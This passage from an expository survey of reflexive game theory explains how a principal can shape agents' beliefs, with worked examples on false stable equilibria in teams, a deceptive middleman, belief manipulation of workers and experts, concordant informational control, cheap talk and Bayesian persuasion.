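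The conclusion does hold when the only uncertain facts are the agents' types and each agent knows its own. Agent 2's belief about its own type is then correct, so anyone who is right about that belief is also right about the type.

Actions do not always reveal types. In the book's account of a stable equilibrium, every belief about an agent's type must assign the agent a type for which its action would be a best response to the other agents' actions. If only one type meets this condition for each agent, the types are commonknowledge, but if more than one does, some false beliefs can survive.

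The book's model of resource allocation includes an error of this kind. A principal has one unit of a resource to divide among three agents, who want 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Each agent requests an amount between 0 and 1, and if the requests add up to more than one unit, the principal scales them down in proportion. At equilibrium the agents request 0.4, 0.6 and 1. These add up to 2, so each agent gets half of its request, which gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

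The first two agents get exactly what they want, and the others can work out from their requests how much they want. The third agent requests the maximum and still gets less than it wants. It would make the same request if it wanted 0.5 or 0.9, so the other agents can keep a false belief about how much it wants, as long as the amount they believe is at least 0.5. The division is the same as it would be if everyone knew the truth.

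### What happens after a surprise

*Reflexive games* (Chkhartishvili, 2008; in English, 2010) examines games that the same agents play several times. If some or all of the agents see actions or payoffs they did not expect, the awareness structure changes, which Chkhartishvili calls the transformation of the structure.

The 2004 book models each round in two steps. The agent first corrects its beliefs, then chooses an equilibrium action under the new beliefs. To correct its beliefs, it needs a rule that combines its current awareness structure with the structures that would explain what it has just seen. The agent considers only the latest round, not the whole history of the game.

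An agent needs the rule because a surprise shows that some belief was wrong, but often not which one. In the two-firm market described earlier, suppose that firm 1 takes it to be common knowledge that θ is 8. It makes 2 units, expects its competitor to make 2, and expects a price of 4. If the price is 6 instead, θ may be 10, or the competitor may have made nothing, or θ may be slightly higher than firm 1 believed and the competitor's output slightly lower. If the competitor made nothing, it may have been pessimistic about demand, or it may have expected firm 1 to produce a large amount.

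Novikov and Chkhartishvili had no general results on where such corrections lead. The same one-round game can develop in many ways, depending on the rule the agents use to revise their beliefs, and a combination of beliefs and actions that persists under one rule may not persist under another. Novikov and Chkhartishvili therefore studied simple special cases.

In one of these, the agents learn the truth. Two firms produce outputs x_1 and x_2 and sell at a price of 5 − x_1 − x_2. Firm i's costs are x_i²/(2r_i), where r_i is its type, so a higher type means lower costs. Each firm knows the demand and its own type, and sees the other's output after each round. Both types are really 1, but at first firm 1 thinks that firm 2's type is 1.5, and firm 2 thinks that firm 1's type is 0.5.

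If each firm assumes its own view is common knowledge, firm 1 makes 1.19 units and expects firm 2 to make 1.43, but firm 2 makes 1.36. Firm 1 calculates that 1.36 would be the best response to its own output if firm 2's type were 1.26, so it moves its estimate of that type part of the way from 1.5 to 1.26. Firm 2 expected firm 1 to make 0.91 and sees 1.19, so it raises its estimate of firm 1's type from 0.5 toward 0.95.

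Neither of these targets is the true value, because each firm assumes that the other correctly predicted its output. Firm 2 was in fact responding to the 0.91 it expected. But in all three of the book's simulations, which start from different mistakes, both estimates move steadily toward the true value of 1, and the outputs approach the common-knowledge equilibrium of 1.25 each. No wrong estimate can survive here, because only one type can explain a given pair of outputs.

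### A team that works smoothly on false beliefs

In other cases, agents stop correcting their beliefs before they reach the truth. Novikov's *Game-Theoretical Models of Team Building* (2005) defines a team as a set of agents whose choices fit their beliefs about one another, so each member does what the others expect. This definition does not require the beliefs to be true.

The members of Novikov's team share a fixed amount of work, which he sets equal to 1, and want to minimize their total costs. In the version he works out, member i's costs are y_i²/(2r_i), where y_i is the member's share of the work and r_i its efficiency. Total costs are lowest when each member's share of the work equals its share of the team's total efficiency. Each member knows its own efficiency and estimates the others'. It uses these estimates to calculate its own share, sees how much the others do, and corrects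 the estimates.

Suppose two members have efficiencies of 1.5 and 2.5. The best division of the work is 0.375 and 0.625. Member 1 initially puts member 2's efficiency at 1.8, and member 2 puts member 1's at 2.2. Member 1 therefore does 1.5/(1.5 + 1.8), or about 0.455, and member 2 does 2.5/(2.5 + 2.2), or about 0.532. This leaves a little over 1% of the work undone. Each member sees the other do slightly less than expected and lowers its estimate of the other's efficiency.

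In Novikov's simulation, the estimates settle at 1.747 and 2.147. The members do about 0.46 and 0.54 of the work, so all of it gets done, and each sees the other do exactly what it expected. Member 1 had underestimated member 2 from the start, and the corrections have made this error worse. The less efficient member does far more than its optimal share, and total costs are about 3% higher than necessary.

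The corrections stop there because each member expects the other to do whatever remains of the work. Its expectation comes true as soon as the two shares add up to 1. If r_12 is member 1's estimate of member 2's efficiency and r_21 is member 2's estimate of member 1's, this condition is

r_1/(r_1 + r_12) + r_2/(r_2 + r_21) = 1,

which simplifies to r_12 · r_21 = r_1 · r_2. The condition restricts only the product of the two estimates, so infinitely many pairs of estimates satisfy it, and only one of these pairs is correct. The others can support any division of the work. Member 1 could even do 90% of it indefinitely, if it put member 2's efficiency at 0.17 and member 2 put member 1's at 22.5.

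The team's outcome depends on its members' initial beliefs and on how they revise them. Suppose each of the two members moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward the value that would explain the other's latest action. The ratio of the two estimates then stays constant, so the members reach the truth only if that ratio was correct at the start. A principal who knows the revision rule can calculate which initial beliefs lead to a given division of work.

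Novikov also simulated a team of three with efficiencies of 1.8, 2 and 2.2, in which each member initially believed that the others' efficiency was 2. Total costs are lowest when the members do 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37 of the work. After 200 rounds they were doing 0.316, 0.339 and 0.345, which raised total costs only about 0.2% above the minimum. Most of their estimates were still wrong, even though, according to the 2004 book, expected and observed actions agreed to four decimal places. When the team started from another set of initial beliefs, two rules for revising them led to different divisions of the work.

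Member 1 in the team of two would discover that its belief was false if it could also see member 2's costs. It would expect them to be about 0.083 and find that they were 0.058. Since costs are y²/(2r), it could work out member 2's true efficiency of 2.5 from a single round. Novikov concludes that managers can build better teams by letting the members learn through joint work and by giving them all the essential information. The 2004 book adds that the tasks should be varied to bring out differences between the members.

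It is less clear how common false equilibria are. Suppose each of n agents knows its own type and takes its beliefs about the others' types to be common knowledge. If the agents see one another's actions, stability imposes n(n − 1) equations on n(n − 1) unknown beliefs. The correct beliefs always solve these equations, so a false equilibrium requires a second solution. The 2004 book conjectures that second solutions are the exception, and that the team model allows them only because its members interact in a special way. In that model, every member expects the shares to add up to 1, so some of the equations are redundant.

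The school's own applications do not settle the question. Novikov's lecture lists eighteen applied models and marks only four as having no stable equilibria except true ones: Cournot competition (firms choosing their outputs, as in the markets above), resource allocation, contests and corruption. In the other fourteen, informational control widens the range of possible outcomes, but the list doesn't show how many of the added outcomes are stable. The conjecture also depends on what agents observe. A team member who sees only the team's total costs has a single equation for its n − 1 estimates of the others, so many more false estimates can fit what it sees.

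## How does a principal choose which beliefs to create?

If a principal knows which equilibrium each awareness structure leads to, it can work backward from the result it wants to the beliefs that would produce it. The hardest part, according to Novikov and Chkhartishvili's 2004 book, is working out the link between beliefs and actions; the rest is an optimization problem.

### The principal's problem

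Let Φ(x, I) be the principal's payoff when the agents have awareness structure I and choose actions x. The payoff depends on I as well as x because creating beliefs may reduce the payoff. The principal picks I from the structures that it can create and that have at least one equilibrium.

A structure may have several equilibria, so the principal also has to decide which of them to count on. Under the benevolence hypothesis, the agents settle on the equilibrium that suits the principal best, and the problem is to find

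max_I max_x Φ(x, I),

where x ranges over the informational equilibria of I. A cautious principal counts on the worst equilibrium instead, which is the principle of the guaranteed result, and solves

max_I min_x Φ(x, I).

Novikov's 2026 survey describes benevolence as the school's default assumption. The school assumes the worst mainly about unknown parameters, and less often about the choice among equilibria.

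One model in the 2004 book includes the cost of creating beliefs. Suppose 20% of voters always support a proposal, 30% always oppose it, and 50% are undecided. An undecided voter supports the proposal with a probability equal to the overall support they expect. Overall support p then satisfies p = 0.2 + 0.5p, so it is 40%. A campaigner has enough money either to turn half of the opponents into undecided voters or to make the undecided voters believe that this has happened.

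The real change raises support to 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.4, or 46%. If the campaigner spreads the rumour instead, the undecided voters expect support of 57%, the solution to p = 0.2 + 0.65p, and actual support rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.57, or about 49%. The rumour works better only because the model assumes that nobody notices the real change. If the voters noticed it, support would reach 57%. Novikov and Chkhartishvili find that a campaigner with a small budget should spend all of it on either the real change or the rumour, and that the rumour is the better choice when enough voters are undecided.

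They also state the control problem in a form that does not require a payoff for the principal. The question is then which actions the principal can bring about at all, meaning the actions that are an equilibrium under at least one feasible structure. A principal that wants a guarantee needs a structure under which the desired actions are the only equilibrium. (The book's formal condition is different. It requires that only one structure lead to those actions, which would not rule out other equilibria under that structure.)

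In either form, the principal can also require the equilibrium to be stable, meaning that every real and phantom agent sees the outcome it expected. The undecided voters in the example expected support of 57% and saw 49%, so they would stop believing the rumour after the vote.

### What can the principal tell the agents?

A message from the principal rarely describes a whole awareness structure, so the agents must fill in the rest. Novikov and Chkhartishvili's 2002 book assumes they do this in simple ways. An agent that hears only a value of θ assumes that the others use the same value. An agent that also hears what the others believe assumes that each of them thinks everyone shares its own belief. Agents do not speculate further. If they did, an agent might always suspect that the others had secret information, and could then make no prediction about them.

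The principal's options depend on the kind of message it sends. The 2004 book compares four kinds in the two-firm market described earlier. It uses a different range for θ, but suppose again that everyone knows θ lies between 8 and 12.

| What the principal tells the firms | Outputs it can bring about | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| The same value of θ to both, publicly | Equal outputs from 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
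| A different value to each, with both values public | Unequal outputs as well, such as 1.5 and 3.5 | 4 to 6 |
| One value publicly, then another to each firm in private | As little as 1.67 from both, or as much as 3.33 | 3.33 to 6.67 |
| To each in private, a value and what its competitor believes | Any two outputs from 1.5 to 3.5 | 3 to 7 |

To get the highest total, the principal tells each firm that θ is 12 and that its competitor believes it is 8. Each firm assumes this disagreement is common knowledge, so it expects its competitor to make 1.5 units and makes 3.5 itself.

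Statements about other people's beliefs can lead to strange results. In another of the book's models, three experts rate a project from 0 to 1, and the final rating is the average of their reports. Each expert wants the final rating to match their own opinion, and the three opinions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the opinions are common knowledge, the experts report 0, 0.5 and 1, and the final rating is 0.5.

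The organizer wants a rating of 0.8. It persuades the first expert that the other two hold the opinion 0.2 and think everyone shares it. The first expert expects both of them to report 0.2, and therefore reports 0.8 to bring the average up to 0.4. The organizer does the same with the second and third experts, using 0.35 and 0.5 in place of 0.2, and they also report 0.8. The panel unanimously adopts a rating that none of its members agrees with, and an outsider would find nothing wrong with the procedure. The experts, however, will see that the result is not what they expected, so the method is unlikely to work on them again.

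Novikov and Chkhartishvili also retell an experiment by the owner of an American company that imported beef. Sales agents made one group of customers a standard offer, told a second group that imports would soon fall, and told a third group that imports would soon fall and that few people knew about it. The second group ordered twice as much as the first, and the third ordered six times as much as the first. The second and third groups received the same information about supply, and differed only in what they were told about others' knowledge.

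### Forecasts that change what they predict

A principal can also forecast something that depends on the agents' actions, such as a price or an election result. Novikov and Chkhartishvili call this an active forecast. It may come true only because someone made it, or fail for the same reason, as when drivers hear a forecast of a traffic jam and avoid the road.

On the evening of 6 January 1981, the investment adviser Joseph Granville telegraphed his clients that share prices would fall sharply and that they should sell the next day. On 7 January, shares on the New York Stock Exchange lost about $40 billion. Because such a forecast can help cause the fall it predicts, its accuracy is poor evidence that the forecaster understood the market. Novikov and Chkhartishvili measure a forecast's accuracy, the difference between the forecast and the outcome, separately from its effectiveness, which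 is how good the outcome is for the principal.

The two can conflict, as a calculation with the 2004 book's model of advertising shows. Suppose a quarter of consumers would buy a product anyway. Each of the others buys it with a probability equal to the square root of the share of people they expect to buy it. If they know the true figure of 25%, they buy with probability 0.5, and 62.5% of all consumers end up buying. If the seller convinces them that 49% will buy, they buy with probability 0.7, and the total is 77.5%. The only announcement that comes exactly true is that everyone will buy. (The book also counts an announcement as stable if more people buy than the seller said.)

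Now suppose that each percentage point of exaggeration costs the seller as much as half a percentage point of sales. Convincing people that everyone will buy adds 37.5 points to sales and costs 37.5, so the seller gains nothing. The most profitable claim is that about 56% will buy, which turns out to be wrong because sales then reach 81%. This exaggeration costs about 16 points.

### The middleman who can agree to any split

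In the example of the middleman and the manufacturer, the middleman is the principal, and it pays to keep its message credible. It reports a price r to the manufacturer, whose agreed share of the income is λ. The manufacturer has no other information and believes the report, so it chooses the output y that maximizes λry − c(y), where c(y) is its cost. The middleman sells the goods at the true price, pays the manufacturer the expected income λry, and keeps the rest.

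Suppose the market price is 10 and producing y units costs the manufacturer y²/2. The manufacturer's best output is then λr, where r is the price the middleman reports. The middleman keeps 10 − λr on each unit, so it earns λr(10 − λr). This is highest when λr = 5, so the middleman can always reach the maximum by reporting a price of 5/λ.

| Manufacturer's agreed share | Reported price | Output | Middleman earns | Manufacturer's profit | Middleman's income and manufacturer's profit under a true report |
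|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.50 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 24 and 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 and 12.5 |
| 80% | 6.25 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 16 and 32 |

The middleman can therefore agree to any split. In effect it buys the goods at 5 per unit, and the agreed share only determines the price it has to report. When the share is below 50%, the manufacturer gains from the lie. At 40%, the middleman overstates the price and pays the manufacturer 25, although 40% of the true revenue would be only 20. It does this because the higher output is worth more to it than the extra payment.

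Novikov and Chkhartishvili prove that the middleman can do this for a wide class of cost functions. In each case there is one share at which the middleman does best by reporting the truth. For costs proportional to y^α, with α greater than 1, that share is 1/α at any market price.

The lie is stable as long as the manufacturer sees only its own income. With a share of 80%, the manufacturer could discover the lie by looking up the market price and then demand another 15.

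### Workers who each think they did everything

In another of the book's models, a group of workers shares a target. Suppose two workers each receive a bonus worth 8 if together they do at least 5 units of work, and nothing otherwise. For each worker, the effort of doing y units is equivalent to a loss of y²/2, so neither would do more than 4.

If the target is common knowledge, any division of the 5 units in which neither worker does more than 4 is an equilibrium. Doing no work is also an equilibrium, because neither worker would do all 5 units alone. Under the benevolence hypothesis, the principal can count on 5 units, but the guaranteed result is zero.

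A small disagreement is enough to prevent any cooperation. Suppose it is common knowledge that the first worker thinks the target is 5 and the second thinks it is 5.1. If they did 5 units in total, the second worker would expect no bonus and would stop working. If they did 5.1, the first worker would cut back by 0.1. The only equilibrium is that nobody works.

A principal that can choose the workers' beliefs has far more control. Suppose it wants the first worker to do 2 units and the second to do 3. It convinces the first worker that the target is 2 and that the second worker thinks it is 1. It convinces the second worker that the target is 3 and that the first worker thinks it is 1. Each worker believes this disagreement is common knowledge.

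The first worker now expects no help, believing that the second knows the first will do 2 units to secure the bonus and thinks this is more than enough. The first worker therefore does 2 units, and by the same reasoning the second does 3. Together they reach the real target of 5 and both receive the bonus they expected, each believing that they did all the work and that everyone knows it.

If the workers see only whether they receive the bonus, this equilibrium is stable. It is also the only equilibrium under these beliefs, so the principal can count on 5 units even if it assumes the worst. Novikov and Chkhartishvili show that the same method works for any division in which every worker does some work, the total reaches the target, and each worker's costs are less than the bonus. The principal could even get 3.9 units from each worker, far more than the target requires. But the deception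 would fail if either worker could see the total. In the original division, for example, the first worker expects a total of 2 and would see 5.

### When observation leaves the principal no power

The manufacturer and the workers don't see the facts that determine their pay. The principal has much less power when the agents see everything about one another that affects their payoffs.

The book's corruption example uses the earlier game, in which official i takes x_i in bribes and gets a payoff of x_i − x_i·S/r_i. S is the total taken by all the officials, and r_i is higher for officials who take the penalties less seriously. If there are three officials and each has r_i = 4, each takes 1 at equilibrium.

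An anti-corruption agency might try to persuade each official that both colleagues have a value of 5, and that this is common knowledge. Officials who expect more corruption around them also expect heavier penalties, so they take less. If the agency succeeds, each official takes 0.5 and expects the other two to take 3 between them. This halves corruption, but each official sees the other two take only 1 in total and realizes that the agency's story was false.

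As explained earlier, every stable equilibrium of this game is true, and here the only true equilibrium is for each official to take 1. Novikov and Chkhartishvili conclude that officials' beliefs about one another cannot change the level of corruption in a stable equilibrium. (This requires a single equilibrium under common knowledge. If there were several, beliefs could still determine which one occurs.) To change that level, the agency would have to change r_i itself. If all three officials took the penalties more seriously and r_i fell to 3, the total would fall from 3 to 2.25, and the officials would not reverse this after seeing one another's bribes.

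Observation has the same effect in the earlier model of resource allocation, where three agents want 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 of a unit and request 0.4, 0.6 and 1. Suppose the principal wants to favour the third agent and persuades the first that the others want only 0.3 and 0.4. The first agent thinks there is enough for everyone and requests just 0.2. If the others still request 0.6 and 1, the first agent gets 0.11 instead of 0.2, and the third gets 0.56 instead of 0.5. But the agents see one another's requests, so the first agent goes back to requesting 0.4 in the next round.

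The case of contests is less clear. Suppose an organizer sells two identical lots to four bidders, who would pay at most 10, 8, 5 and 3. The two highest bidders win and pay what they bid. According to the 2004 book, if these limits are common knowledge, the first two bidders offer just over 5, which is enough to keep the third bidder out. The organizer could raise the price by persuading the first two that the third bidder's limit is 7.

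Novikov and Chkhartishvili argue that such a scheme can't be stable. In their account, all the bidders in a stable contest hold the same belief about the strongest loser's limit, and that loser knows the true figure. In this scheme, the third bidder expects the lots to sell for just over 5 but sees them sell for just over 7.

But this surprise does not bring the price down. The third bidder learns that the others overestimate its limit, but it still won't pay 7. The first two bidders see what they expected, because a bidder with a limit of 7 would have stayed out too. From then on nobody is surprised, so the inflated price satisfies the book's general definition of stability.

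Attempts to change who wins do fail when bidders can observe the result. Suppose the organizer persuades the second bidder that the third would pay up to 9. The second bidder expects the lots to sell for more than 8 and stays out. If the other bidders know this, the first and third win with offers just over 3, and the second bidder can see that it should have taken part.

### Creating the beliefs

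Novikov and Chkhartishvili leave the question of how to create the chosen beliefs to psychology and sociology. This gap matters more in some models than in others. The middleman only has to make the manufacturer believe a single number. The principal with two workers has to give each of them a false target and a false idea of what the other believes, and the scheme fails if they talk to each other. In the model with three experts, the organizer knows everyone's opinion, while each expert knows only their own. Novikov and Chkhartishvili think it more realistic to assume that everyone has some idea of the others' opinions, which would leave the organizer with fewer options.

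In their 2002 book, Novikov and Chkhartishvili give a partial answer, the principle of trust. A principal that knows how an agent combines a message with its existing beliefs can work out which belief each message will produce. One can then solve the problem as if the agent believed whatever the principal told it, provided that the principal chooses only among beliefs it can bring about. If the agent ignores every message, the only such belief is the one it already has. Novikov and Chkhartishvili call it a fairly strong assumption that the principal knows how the agent will combine messages with existing beliefs.

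## What can a principal achieve when the agent distrusts its messages?

An agent may believe whatever the principal tells it, compare the messages with what happens afterwards, or ask why the principal chose to send them. Chkhartishvili's 2013 lecture works through one example under each of these assumptions.

A single agent chooses an action x and receives θx − x²/2. It might be a firm that makes x units at a cost of x²/2 and sells them at a price of θ each. The price is 1, 3 or 7, each with probability one third, and only the principal knows which. The firm does best to make as many units as the average of the prices it considers possible. Without a message, it makes (1 + 3 + 7)/3 = 11/3 units.

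### An agent that believes anything

The principal can send one of seven messages, each listing the prices that are still possible. For example, if it sends {3, 7}, the firm rules out a price of 1 and makes 5 units.

| Message | {1} | {3} | {7} | {1, 3} | {1, 7} | {3, 7} | {1, 3, 7} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11/3 |

If the firm believes everything, the principal can bring about any of these outputs, whatever the true price is.

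### An agent that checks results

Now suppose the firm sees its profit afterwards. If the message is {1, 3}, the firm makes 2 units and expects a profit of 0 or 4. If the price is actually 7, its profit is 12, and it knows the message was false. Only messages that include the true price pass this check. When the price is 7, the principal can still get an output of 7, 5, 4 or 11/3, but no longer 1, 2 or 3.

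The principal's loss depends on how close its interests are to the firm's, measured by a number α. In the lecture, the principal's payoff is αθx − x²/2, so it wants the firm to make αθ units. If α is 1, they want the same output, and if α is 2, the principal wants twice the output that is best for the firm. The payoff falls equally on both sides of αθ, so the principal prefers the available output nearest to αθ.

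When α is 2, the check doesn't hurt the principal. The principal wants outputs of 2, 6 and 14 at prices of 1, 3 and 7. It can get outputs of 2, 5 and 7 by sending {1, 3}, {3, 7} and {7} respectively. These messages are all true, and no lie would bring the outputs closer to what it wants. Its average payoff is 31. When α is 3, the check does hurt the principal. At a price of 3 it then wants 9 units, and it could get 7 from a trusting firm but only 5 from one that checks.

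This kind of check is weak because the firm considers each message on its own. A firm that kept records would notice that the price turned out to be 1 every time it heard {1, 3}. If 1 and 3 were equally likely after that message, the chance of getting 1 ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024. The firm would then read {1, 3} as 1 and {3, 7} as 3, and the principal's true messages would no longer mislead it.

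### An agent that knows it is being steered

A suspicious firm can see this without playing ten rounds. In the lecture's example, the firm reasons that the principal's message is meant to produce an action that suits the principal, and wonders whether that action also suits the firm. In *The coordinated information management*, Chkhartishvili (2011) proposed a model in which agents know that the principal is steering them but still trust its messages. The English version, Chkhartishvili (2012), calls this concordant informational control.

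In the lecture's version, the principal first announces which message it will send at each price. It then learns the price and sends a message, and the firm acts. The firm can learn from a message only which prices lead the principal to send it. The announcement therefore amounts to a partition, a division of the possible prices into cells that don't overlap. Under the partition {1}, {3, 7}, for instance, the principal promises to reveal only whether the price is 1.

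The principal can break this promise. The firm has reason to trust the messages only if, at every price, the principal does at least as well by reporting the true cell as by reporting any other. A partition that meets this condition is called concordant.

Under full disclosure, the principal promises to report the exact price, and the firm makes 1, 3 or 7 units to match the report. At a price of 3, the principal wants 3α units. It reports the truth if 3α is at least as close to 3 as to 1 or 7, so 3α must lie between 2 and 5. At a price of 7, it reports the truth if 7α is at least 5, the midpoint between 3 and 7. At a price of 1, α must be at most 2. All three conditions hold if α is between 5/7 and 5/3.

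For the groups {7} and {1, 3}, the outputs are 7 and 2, with a midpoint of 4.5. The principal must want at least 4.5 units when the price is 7 and at most 4.5 when it is 3, so α must be between 9/14 and 3/2. For the groups {1} and {3, 7}, the outputs are 1 and 5, with a midpoint of 3, so α must be between 1 and 3.

The partition {3}, {1, 7} is never concordant. It leads to outputs of 3 and 4, so the principal would have to want at least 3.5 units when the price is 1 and at most 3.5 when the price is 3. This is impossible because the principal always wants three times as much at a price of 3 as at a price of 1. Silence, the partition with a single cell, is always concordant because the principal has no other cell to report.

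To compare the partitions, suppose the average price in a cell is m. The firm makes m units, and the principal's average payoff over that cell is αm² − m²/2, or (α − 1/2)m². The principal's overall payoff is therefore (α − 1/2) times the average squared output.

| Partition | Output at prices 1, 3 and 7 | Concordant if α is | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {3}, {7} | 1, 3, 7 | 5/7 to 5/3 | 59/3 × (α − 1/2) |
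| {7}, {1, 3} | 2, 2, 7 | 9/14 to 3/2 | 19 × (α − 1/2) |
| {1}, {3, 7} | 1, 5, 5 | 1 to 3 | 17 × (α − 1/2) |
| {3}, {1, 7} | 4, 3, 4 | never | – |
| {1, 3, 7} | 11/3 each time | any positive number | 121/9 × (α − 1/2) |

The principal's best concordant partition is full disclosure when α is between 5/7 and 5/3. It is {7}, {1, 3} when α is between 9/14 and 5/7, and {1}, {3, 7} when α is between 5/3 and 3. For all other values of α, the principal can do no better than stay silent.

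The lecture instead recommends silence whenever α is above 5/3, because of an arithmetic error. Its figure for silence is 169/9, or 13²/9, but the three prices add up to 11, so the correct figure is 121/9, or about 13.4. The error puts silence above the 17 for {1}, {3, 7}, when it should be below. A principal can therefore tell a wary firm something useful even if the principal wants up to three times the output that is best for the firm.

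The firm's average profit is half the average of the squared outputs. So as long as α is above 1/2, the firm and the principal rank the partitions the same way before the price is known. Their interests conflict only once the principal knows the price and may want to misreport it.

### Concordant control and cheap talk

Economists call communication cheap talk if the messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and the receiver can't verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows the value of a variable and a receiver whose subsequent action affects them both. It finds that in equilibrium the sender always divides the possible values into cells and in effect reports only which cell contains the true value. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes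 in the proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof.

Concordant control is equivalent to cheap talk, at least in this example. Both require that the sender cannot gain by reporting a different cell of the partition. The principal's announcement at the start is not binding. The principal uses it only to indicate which equilibrium the firm should expect, since there are four concordant partitions when α is between 1 and 3/2.

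Crawford and Sobel also showed, under further assumptions, that signalling is more informative when the two sides have more similar preferences. The same happens here. The best concordant partition has three cells when α is close to 1, then two and finally one as α moves further away.

According to Novikov, reflexive control differs from cheap talk mainly in that the agents accept the principal's message "without strategic decoding". This is true of the middleman, the workers and the agents in other models who take messages at face value, but not of the firm in concordant control, which asks what the principal would gain from a lie.

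### What a binding promise is worth

In the Western theory of Bayesian persuasion, the receiver is just as suspicious, but the sender can't break its commitments. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) describes the standard model, which Kamenica and Gentzkow published in 2011. The sender chooses how to generate information about the unknown state and commits to revealing the result. The receiver knows the sender's choice and updates its beliefs accordingly.

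Suppose again that α is 2. If the principal had to follow its announced rule, it would choose full disclosure, for an average payoff of 59/3 × 3/2, or 29.5. If it can break the rule, full disclosure fails when the price is 3, because the principal then wants the firm to produce 6 units. The firm produces only 3 if told the true price, which gives the principal 13.5, but it produces 7 if it believes a report that the price is 7, which gives the principal 17.5. The firm anticipates this lie, so it doesn't trust a report of 7. The principal then has to use the partition {1}, {3, 7}, which doesn't distinguish 3 from 7 and gives it an average payoff of 25.5. It could not do better by randomizing its reports.

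The power to bind itself is therefore worth 4 to the principal, and the firm would gain from it too.

| When α is 2 | Principal's average payoff | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| The firm takes vague but true messages at face value | 31 | 9 |
| The principal must follow its announced rule | 29.5 | 9.83 |
| The principal is free to lie, and the firm knows it | 25.5 | 8.5 |
| The principal stays silent | 20.17 | 6.72 |

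The wary firm earns less overall than the naive one. The naive firm makes too much when the price is 1 or 3, but when the price is 7 it believes the principal and makes the most profitable amount. The wary firm can't tell 7 from 3, so it makes 5 units at either price, which is too few when the price is 7. Compared with the naive firm, it earns 0.5 more when the price is 1, the same when it is 3, and 2 less when it is 7.

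The principal gains nothing from a binding promise if α is between 5/7 and 5/3, because full disclosure is credible without one. It also gains nothing if α is below 1/2, because it would choose silence either way.

Commitment doesn't always lead to full disclosure. In Arieli and Stewart's example, a seller wants a buyer to adopt a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. The buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 3 from a bad one, so it adopts only if it believes the product has at least a 3/4 chance of being good. The seller gains 1 whenever the buyer adopts.

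With unverifiable messages and no commitment, the seller would always call the product good, so the buyer would ignore the claim and never adopt. With full disclosure, the buyer would adopt half the time. A seller who can commit does better by choosing a test that every good product passes and that a bad one passes with probability 1/3. Two thirds of all products then pass, and three quarters of these are good, which is just enough to persuade the buyer. The buyer therefore adopts two thirds of the time, even though it knows exactly how the test works and why the seller chose it.

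The lecture's definition of concordant control doesn't cover such a test, because it has the principal send a fixed message in each state. The test has to give a random result when the product is bad.

### Substitutes for a binding promise

As Arieli and Stewart point out, commitment in the standard model means that the receiver sees how the sender gathers information, and that the sender discloses everything it finds and can't falsify the results. The sender may not need all of these conditions.

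Sometimes it's enough that the principal can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces models of this kind, in which a sender may withhold information but not misstate it, to papers by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981. In the pricing example, the principal would then have the same messages to choose from as when the firm checks results, because each message must include the true price. But the firm would also draw conclusions from what the principal leaves out.

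When α is 2, this leads the principal to disclose every price. At a price of 7 the principal wants as much output as possible, so it proves that the price is 7. If it sends {3, 7} instead, the firm concludes that the price is 3. The firm likewise takes {1, 3} to mean 1, because at a price of 3 the principal would have ruled out 1. The principal gets 29.5, the same as if it had made a binding promise.

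Arieli and Stewart show that a sender who can't falsify test results may do as well as under full commitment, even if it chooses which results to show and the receiver doesn't know how many tests it ran. Suppose a seller can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. It uses a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass 20% of the time. It runs the test as often as it can and shows the buyer one pass, if there is one.

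With these repeated attempts, a bad product gets at least one pass with probability 1/3, the same as under commitment. A buyer who sees a pass therefore still puts the chance of a good product at 3/4 and adopts. If the buyer knew that the seller had run only one test, a pass would raise that chance to 5/6. The seller has to use a stricter test because the buyer allows for failures the seller may be hiding.

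This result requires that the sender can always run at least one test, and that the receiver has a response to unexpected disclosures that is bad enough for the sender to deter it from departing from the plan. The second condition always holds if the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state, as a seller does who only wants the product adopted.

Repeated interaction can also substitute for commitment. Arieli and Stewart cite work by Best and Quigley and by Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti in which a sender who wants to protect its reputation can, under some conditions, come close to the full-commitment payoff with cheap talk. In the pricing example, suppose that α is 2, that the firm sees its profit after each round, and that the principal has promised full disclosure. If the principal reports a price of 7 when the true price is 3, the firm produces 7 units and discovers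 the lie when it loses 3.5 instead of earning the 24.5 it expected.

The principal gains 4 by lying. If the firm from then on trusts only the messages {1} and {3, 7}, the principal loses an average of 4 in every later round. If the principal values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, these losses have a present value of 4δ/(1 − δ). This is at least as large as the gain when δ is at least 1/2, so the principal will then keep its promise. Seeing the results did little to protect the firm in the one-round example, but with repeated rounds it makes honesty worthwhile for the principal.

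Other models make the promise only partly reliable. In a model by Min, which Novikov's survey describes, the promise holds with a given probability, and the sender's payoff never falls as this probability rises. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin study a sender who can alter its report with some probability.

In the pricing example with α equal to 2, a promise of full disclosure that binds half the time raises the principal's average payoff by only a third as much as one that always binds. Suppose that the principal can report what it likes the other half of the time, that the firm can't tell when, and that the principal tells the truth when it has nothing to gain from lying. When it is free and the price is 3, it reports 7. A report of 7 then comes from a price of 7 two thirds of the time and from a price of 3 one third of the time, so the firm produces 17/3, or about 5.67, units. The principal's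 average payoff is 26.8, compared with 25.5 without any promise and 29.5 with a fully binding one.

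## What if an agent is unsure, or does not know who else is involved?

The wary firm in the last example did not know the price, but it was the only agent, so no other agent had to reason about its doubts. With several agents, the belief trees described earlier cannot represent doubt, because every real and phantom agent is certain of a single value at each level. Chkhartishvili introduced multiple awareness structures in the 2008 article on repeated games to remove this restriction.

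### Worlds and versions

A multiple awareness structure consists of possible worlds. Each world has a state of nature and one version of every agent. The versions of an agent differ in what they know or believe, and each has its own set of worlds it considers possible. One world is real, and the versions in it are the real agents, while all other versions are phantoms.

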